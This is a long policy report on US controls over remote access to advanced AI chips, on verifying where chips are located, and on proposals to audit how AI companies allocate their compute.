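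President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the idea to AI in 2023 by calling for providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce combined the two instructions in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required each provider to run a written identification programme, collecting a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and finding out who ultimately owned or controlled the account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed one too.

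The reports on large training runs would have included the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. An assessor could have compared these reports with what the developer said about the same model. A provider knows the chip-hours but would probably have had to ask the customer for the number of operations, which would have weakened the comparison.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The 2021 order remains in effect, so the department can still require identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

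Even if adopted in full, the proposal would have covered only foreign customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made the operators of very large clusters identify any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

### How the November 2026 rule works

For years, a company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed that view in 2014.

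The new rule still doesn't treat renting out computing time as an export in itself, but it controls the supply of chips according to what their buyers will do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This group is the US list of more than 20 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, although some press reports wrongly describe the rule as covering data centres located in those countries.

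According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, the licence requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre providing such customers with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A customer also counts if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a listed country, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. This is a sensible test for an assessor, because the parent normally controls a subsidiary's computing power.

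The threshold can apply to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The new rule therefore deals better than the 2023 executive order did with companies that spread their work across several sites.

The rule can also apply to a data centre that already has its chips. If the data centre first serves local businesses and later provides computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies, the change of use can require a licence, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Servers built by foreign manufacturers can be covered too. Export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but suppliers can't rely on that exemption here.

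In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. The rule therefore directs data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from those countries must identify their end users.

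These checks create records that companies did not previously have to keep, but the records mostly stay in private companies' files. The bureau would normally see them when a company applies for a licence or when the bureau investigates a company. If an official finds no licence application for a data centre, they can't tell whether the centre has no Chinese customers, too few to reach the threshold, or a supplier that did not ask enough questions.

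A different rule, on exports to China itself, makes the buyer responsible for the checks. Under the Federal Register text from January 2026, certain licences require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also show that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American customers. An assessor could learn something from the exporter's sales figures, but the customer checks are weaker evidence because the company receiving the chips may itself be the one under assessment.

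### Existing customers and American buyers

Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". If most of them comply, the bureau will learn roughly how much American computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad at the end of 2026, which no public source shows today.

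The snapshot would still omit some large users, because the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. The exemption is reasonable for a rule about frontier AI, but it means officials have to know how the chips are being used, because a Chinese company could use the same data centre to rank videos one month and train a model the next.

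The rule's other main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up with someone else. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the transactions are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must make the reports.

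These reports may be more useful than the licences for studying concentrated power. They cover American companies, which hold most of the world's frontier capability, and officials would receive them monthly rather than yearly. Added together, they could show how quickly Microsoft or Amazon was expanding in Malaysia. But they cover only new deliveries in five countries, not chips already in place.

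The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip made for certain foreign designers is not intended for a data centre. This could tell officials more about companies that design their own AI chips, whose designs would not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

### A threshold of about 758 chips

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Because TPP includes bit length, the H100's TPP is about the same at 8 bits.

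The rule's threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

or a little over 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If a customer ran 758 H100s at 40% utilisation for a whole year, they would perform

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. With the other equipment in their servers, they would draw about 1.1 megawatts, close to the minimum size for the proposed federal energy survey. The 2023 executive order's threshold for reporting a cluster was more than 130 times the computing capacity of these chips.

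The threshold is so low that a Chinese company probably couldn't rent enough American chips at one overseas data centre to compete at the frontier without the data centre needing a licence. It will also catch many customers far from the frontier, since OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times the threshold. A licence is therefore weak evidence of how powerful a customer is, and an assessor would need to know how many chips the licence covers.

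TPP also measures speed, not work done. A customer that uses 2,000 H100s for a month exceeds the threshold, but one that uses 700 for a year does not, even though the provider's bills would show that the second used about four times as many chip-hours.

Published summaries also leave some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to covered "companies", which suggests that customers are counted together. Wiley's alert refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests that they are counted separately. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s in one building, their combined total would be above the threshold, but each company would be far below it. Separate figures for each customer would be more useful for judging any one company's power, whichever reading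 the bureau adopts.

### Objections from industry

The bureau issued the rule as "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public had commented. The department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the industry's formal response is not yet complete.

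Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by such rules, singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues to raise. Operators with several sites may have to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. The firm also says the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. That dispute could affect the quality of the records, because an operator that applies for a licence to continue an existing service tells the government what it has been doing, and may hesitate to apply if officials think the service was illegal.

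EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries were consulting companies on the rule's effect on business. The ministries also said they did not condone the use of Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also issued this rule without having written it, which is unusual for an agency. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau still has to process the licences.

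### What went with the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. That rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, objected that it was "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". In its comments (SIA (2025)), the association also complained that the rule would restrict mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The November rule avoids part of this second criticism, at least for data centres, because it has a threshold and exempts recommender systems. The complaint about data is harder to answer while governments know so little about who uses the chips.

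The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this made it possible for companies headquartered in China to obtain advanced chips through their operations in other countries. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for such companies wherever they were. By then it was unclear how many chips had been shipped, which a licensing system would have recorded. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

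The removal also ends the first US export control on model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had applied to certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), guidance issued with the framework listed warning signs for American cloud providers that trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. From licence applications under that control, officials would have learned about some of the organisations abroad due to receive a copy of a frontier model.

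The November rule keeps some of the older rule's provisions, including the worldwide reach of US controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### Who would be missing

The table compares the 2024 proposal, which never took effect, with the November 2026 rule for several kinds of chip user.

| Chip user | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | Identity check if the provider or reseller was covered | Licence, unless exempt |
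| Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in the United States | Identity check; report on a large training run | Apparently none |
| French company renting 5,000 H100s in the United States | Identity check; report on a large training run | None |
| American developer renting 300,000 H100s in the United States | None | None |
| American company installing its own chips in Malaysia | None | Reports on new deliveries |
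| American company using its own chips in the United States | None | None |

The second row follows from the rule's legal basis, since a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country does not seem to cover a data centre in the United States. Congress could close that gap by regulating remote access directly. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, and that the Senate is considering other bills on chips and China.

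The fourth row matters most for concentrated power. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has almost 400 times the computing power at which a Chinese company renting in Malaysia would need a licence. The deal became public, but neither the proposal nor the new rule would have required xAI to report it, because both the customer and the site are American.

Companies that use their own chips have no customer to identify. Google and Meta can train models in their own data centres without any rental contract. They own so much of the world's AI computing power that even a rule covering every cloud customer worldwide would miss a large part of the total. Such a rule would probably also make a developer that rents all its chips look more powerful than a competitor that owns them. A fair comparison would need an internal account of how much computing power each owner gives to its own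 laboratory.

Resellers make it harder to identify who is using the chips, because there may be several customers in a row. A data centre may rent its chips to an intermediary, which rents them to the company that trains a model, so the data centre's bills show the intermediary. The new rule tries to address this by covering computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company and by requiring checks on indirect ownership, but each company in the chain depends on what the next one tells it. Software that tracks a chip's location, such as Nvidia's, doesn't identify a person using the chip from another country.

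The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how long it can take to find out whether a cloud provider has diverted chips. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, American agents and Singaporean police went to Megaspeed's sites to check them. The case has since become a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department, and Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

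## Can the location of a chip be verified?

Published methods can often establish which country or region a chip is in, if its holder admits inspectors or keeps the chip connected. The older method is to check in person, as American agents and Singaporean police did at Megaspeed, and the newer one is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Nvidia has announced that it will make some foreign customers use location software, and Congress may soon require location checks for exported chips. Both measures are meant to stop smuggling to China, not to track American companies' chips inside the United States, where the largest known AI data centres are.

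### Inspectors and serial numbers

In an inventory inspection, the exporter first lists the serial number of every chip or server it ships to an approved site. An inspector later visits the site and compares the serial numbers there with the list. If one is missing, the holder has to explain where that chip or server went.

The inspector need not look at every chip. Suppose the list has 5,000 chips and 250 of them, or 5%, are gone. If the inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

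1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If only 50 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 63%.

An inspection works even if the chips are switched off, and it doesn't depend on software. But it needs staff, and it only shows where the chips were on the day of the inspection. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources for catching smugglers. TechSpot reported the same year that the bureau had no information about where exported chips were.

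Inspection also requires the cooperation of whoever holds the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes there. Huang also testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, but they evidently did not prove where the chips had gone.

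### Timing a chip's reply

In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and returns the signed result, a form of attestation. The server checks that the signature came from the right chip and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back:

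maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip replies in 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. But Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and southern Thailand are all within 1,000 km of Singapore, so the reply doesn't show which country the chip is in. Another server, in Kuala Lumpur, could narrow this down. If the chip answered that server in 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur.

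Real replies take longer than the distance alone would require, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look further away than it is. If the Singapore server had to wait 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so Hong Kong could no longer be ruled out, even if the chip were actually in the next building. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) treats this as a security advantage, since interference can add delay but can't remove it.

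Delay-based checks are least useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip in less than 2 milliseconds to rule out a site across the border. Satellite positioning can't replace these checks because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer explains.

Country-level precision is usually enough for export controls, but someone assessing concentrated power would often want to know which data centre a chip is in. If two rival developers rent buildings a few kilometres apart, delay-based checks would give almost the same result for both.

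The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because the signature identifies the chip only as long as nobody else has the key. The server needs a trustworthy record of which key belongs to which chip, and in practice that record comes from the chipmaker. An assessor therefore has to trust the chipmaker, but has the advantage of not relying on the word of the company holding the chip.

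Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using servers rented from Google's cloud. According to Transformer, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. They thought a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These amounts are very small compared with the value of the chips. But the demonstration used cooperating machines, so it did not test how the system would perform with hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them held by companies that don't want their chips located.

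Some companies may already have location records. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar technology to track its in-house AI chips and protect them against theft. If so, Google has good data on one of the world's largest stocks of AI computing power, though an outside assessor would have to ask Google for it.

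### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company first presented it to large cloud providers as a way to manage their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Customers could use it to monitor performance across their data centres, and the same data could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

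On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence, software that lets companies prove the identity and location of their chips, mandatory for companies outside the United States whose business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds"). The software was unlikely to catch smugglers while it was optional, because a company that had diverted its chips would not have signed up. The records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which is sensible because an inspector can find a machine that the software no longer detects.

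The requirement lets Nvidia and the bureau infer something from a missing record, which they couldn't do before. If a Malaysian neocloud bought 5,000 chips and only 4,000 appeared in the system, they would know which company to question.

So far the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if they were all B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 100,000 chips would equal 250,000 H100s. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and less than the capacity of Colossus 1 alone. The share should rise once the requirement takes effect, but IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) confirms that it applies only to non-US neoclouds. The requirement therefore doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Meta.

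This makes sense as a measure against smuggling, but it is nearly the opposite of the ideal coverage for assessing concentrated power, because the companies with the most computing power are not required to take part.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks, or some equivalent, a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and Huizenga's office reported the vote as 42–0 (*UNANIMOUS*).

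The U.S. Senate bill as introduced defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to cover almost any software, hardware or physical safeguard. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a more specific, amended version as an addition to the House defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, names three mechanisms and allows the Secretary of Commerce to accept others that show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

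| Permitted mechanism | Source of the evidence | What has to be true for it to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | An inspector | The inspector sees everything, at a time the holder did not choose |
| Periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another body the Secretary considers reliable | The company keeps continuous, secure control of its chips and reports honestly |
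| Timed signals through a trusted server | The chip and the server | The chip's key stays secret and the chip is connected |

The bill's "attestations" are declarations by companies, not cryptographic statements generated by chips. They are the weakest of the three options for an assessor. Commerce may set different requirements for different parties, so it could let a large American cloud company vouch for its own chips abroad while requiring foreign companies to accept inspections or timed signals. The American company would have to certify in a verifiable way that it controlled the chips, which offers some protection, but the record of its holdings would still come mostly from the company itself.

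The most useful provision for an assessor is optional. The Secretary may keep a record of covered chips, including "the location and current end-user" of each, and may require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. Such a record would come closer to a register of who holds exported AI chips than any other official source. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify international treaties. Rehman is right that the record would have uses well beyond countering smuggling, but a future Secretary could decide not to keep it.

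The text also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell the bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under the June version the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, officials might never learn which chips have stopped responding to location checks.

The bill's deadlines run from the day it becomes law. If that happened at the end of December 2026, the department would have to:

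- report to Congress on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027 (210 days);
- propose regulations by late September 2027 (270 days);
- issue a final rule and begin requiring the mechanisms by the end of 2027 (one year);
- assess possible improvements by the end of 2028 (two years), and then annually for three more years.

The department could then take up to another two years, until the end of 2030, to require any improvements it chose. The original bill gave it 180 days for the basic mechanisms. Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines and criticises the word "periodic", arguing that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

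The bill does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely), to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply its rules to chips in the United States. The Secretary may waive the bill's requirements if, among other conditions, they would place an undue burden on American competitiveness, but must give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

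Supporters want to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga drafted a similar addition to the previous year's defence bill in August 2025 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The House approved its latest defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but still had to agree on a common text with the Senate. Negotiations over the chip measures continued into the autumn. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed them for the year-end package for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The mechanisms and deadlines could therefore still change.

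### How much smuggling is there?

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to Mollman, Huang said at the December 2026 hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months, and a *New York Times* report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips meant for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, and that smugglers usually re-export chips that a company in a third country imported legally.

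American prosecutors have since brought larger cases. New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* refers to people charged with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and Dorsey puts the proceeds of smuggled sales at $2.5 billion. Charges are only allegations, and a journalist's estimate depends on the documents and people the journalist can find, so neither reveals the total amount of smuggling.

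These amounts are large enough to affect who can train an advanced model. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s, slightly more than in the hypothetical cluster that trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 23 days. If one developer got all of them, it could pass the European threshold, but it would still be far behind the leading American companies. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Smuggling therefore matters more for judging how close a Chinese developer is to the frontier than for ranking the American leaders.

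### Industry, security and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill since 2025. That July, it joined other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also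 notes.

Foster's account comes from one side of a political dispute, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations, but it fits the other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Eighteen days after MIT Technology Review published the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require a class of customers to prove where their chips were. Location checks now seem feasible for Nvidia's recent chips, at least where the customer cooperates. The association has a stronger case on older products, other designers' chips, and reliability at scale.

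Six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology have backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argue that it would make American chip companies more competitive. They may also hope to sell their services to those companies, so their support may not be disinterested either.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that, under the bill as introduced, attackers could use the compulsory tracking feature to break into the chip. Because American and allied customers buy the same chips as everyone else, a flaw in the feature could expose the location of government and military systems or let an attacker shut them down. The center cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed this encryption chip in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year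 later, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access feature, and the chip was never widely used.

The precedent applies more to remote shutdown than to location checks. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A delay-based check requires neither, because it uses a signing ability the chips already have, and it needn't reveal any of the customer's data. The amended bill also drops the request that officials study ways of disabling smuggled chips, a request that was one of the center's main complaints. Some risk remains, because every covered chip would need software that answers an outside server, and a central record of chip locations would be useful to spies.

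Chinese authorities reacted to the tracking proposals by questioning Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add this bill and two other export-control bills to its defence bill, China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy's objection was to be expected. The more important commercial question is whether customers in other countries will come to distrust American chips and buy from Huawei instead. In 2025 Huawei's chips were still too far behind for that to be an easy choice. If customers did switch, assessors would get data from the checks on a shrinking share of the world's chips.

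Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The bill's mechanisms are meant to reveal whether a chip has gone to China *illegally*, so they might not flag thousands of licensed H200s in a Chinese data centre, though an assessor would want to know about those as well.

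### What an assessor could do with the data

Location data would be most valuable combined with the satellite estimates. An analyst who has estimated a building's power still has to guess which chips are inside, and an inventory by serial number would identify them. Sales records don't show where chips go after they are smuggled, but delay-based checks could show how many of a customer's chips no longer respond from the expected region.

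Neither method shows who controls the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training a model. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from xAI, the chips stayed where they were, so a location check would have given the same result before and after the deal. The optional record in the Chip Security Act would add the end-user's name, but officials would have to get it from the companies in the supply chain, as they do under the November rule on remote access.

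The scheme would provide no data on chips in the United States, which the bill leaves out, or on chips made in China for Chinese customers, which never pass through American export controls. The second group is probably growing, since Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. An assessor would still have to rely on estimates from satellite images for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

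## Can it be verified what chips are used for?

Usage verification aims to establish whether a chip is training a new model, answering a customer's question or sitting idle, which a location check can't show. In late 2026 outsiders still depend mostly on what AI companies choose to disclose about how they use their chips. Independent auditors could probably start checking these disclosures soon, but hardware that reliably records its own use is likely to take years to develop.

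### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it allocated its compute during one week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) that week went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For R&D led by AI, the share was about 12%. These figures imply that AI-led work used at most about half of the R&D compute, since 12% of half the total is already 6% of the total.

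Anthropic considers the 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers that screen for misuse. The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to its overall safety effort.

The safety share is even less useful for judging power. Suppose one company uses 500,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, with 6% of that for safety, while a rival uses 100,000, with 20% for safety. The rival has a fifth of the research capacity, which matters more to an assessor than its seemingly greater caution. The percentages don't show this difference unless the companies also publish their totals.

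Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Total compute is easier to verify than the split between safety research and other work, which can be checked only against the company's own logs.

In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Park (2026) says that outsiders could check the split only if the company published its definition of each category along with the figures, and someone independent re-sorted a random sample of jobs. Neither is technically difficult, but the second requires access to the logs.

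Anthropic has begun to give that kind of access to an outside team from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised are also meant to monitor measurements such as these. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but the announcement gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The evaluators may therefore learn how many chips Anthropic devotes to research without being free to tell anyone else.

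Even people who see the evidence can't always tell what it means. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also measured how much of its R&D Claude does. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

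This gives an assessor information that a chip count would not. If two companies have equal numbers of chips and researchers, but one has a model that can lead a quarter of its research, that company may soon pull ahead. But Anthropic's own model did both the investigating and the grading. Park's list of requirements for outside verification includes having a third party or another company's model check the grader.

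Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, published a framework in October 2026 that would make this kind of disclosure compulsory, requiring companies to report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. A legal duty would cover companies that would never volunteer the information. Regulators would also need to prescribe a common method to make the answers comparable, because "AI-led" could otherwise mean something different at each company.

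### An audited account of every chip-hour

The most developed proposal for checking compute allocation comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, which it calls "pacing", and needs a way to check that they have. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any such limit depends on knowing what a company does with all its compute, because prohibited work could otherwise continue on unmonitored chips. Lifland reports "medium" confidence in the argument.

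A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how the disclosures would work. The company would first log every job on its chips, and the chip-hours each job used, in one database. Each entry would record the type of chip and details that depend on the kind of job. For research, these include the person responsible, the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. For customers' requests, they include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the data later feeds into training. The company would also keep a transcript of these requests unless it had promised the customer not to retain one.

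Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would then sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, mainly to separate R&D that makes AI more capable from other R&D. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much compute stood idle, including spare machines, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use.

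Dean and Larsen give an illustrative result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, non-capabilities work makes up about 6% of R&D compute (4 out of 68), which matches the share Anthropic reported for safety research. The table is much more informative than that one figure because it covers all of the company's compute. An assessor could combine the table with an outside estimate of the company's total compute. For example, if OpenAI had divided its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents this way at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million would have gone to capabilities R&D.

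The company would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It would have to explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged to projects that should have been elsewhere, the chance of at least one such project appearing among the 30 would be

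1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would fall to about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

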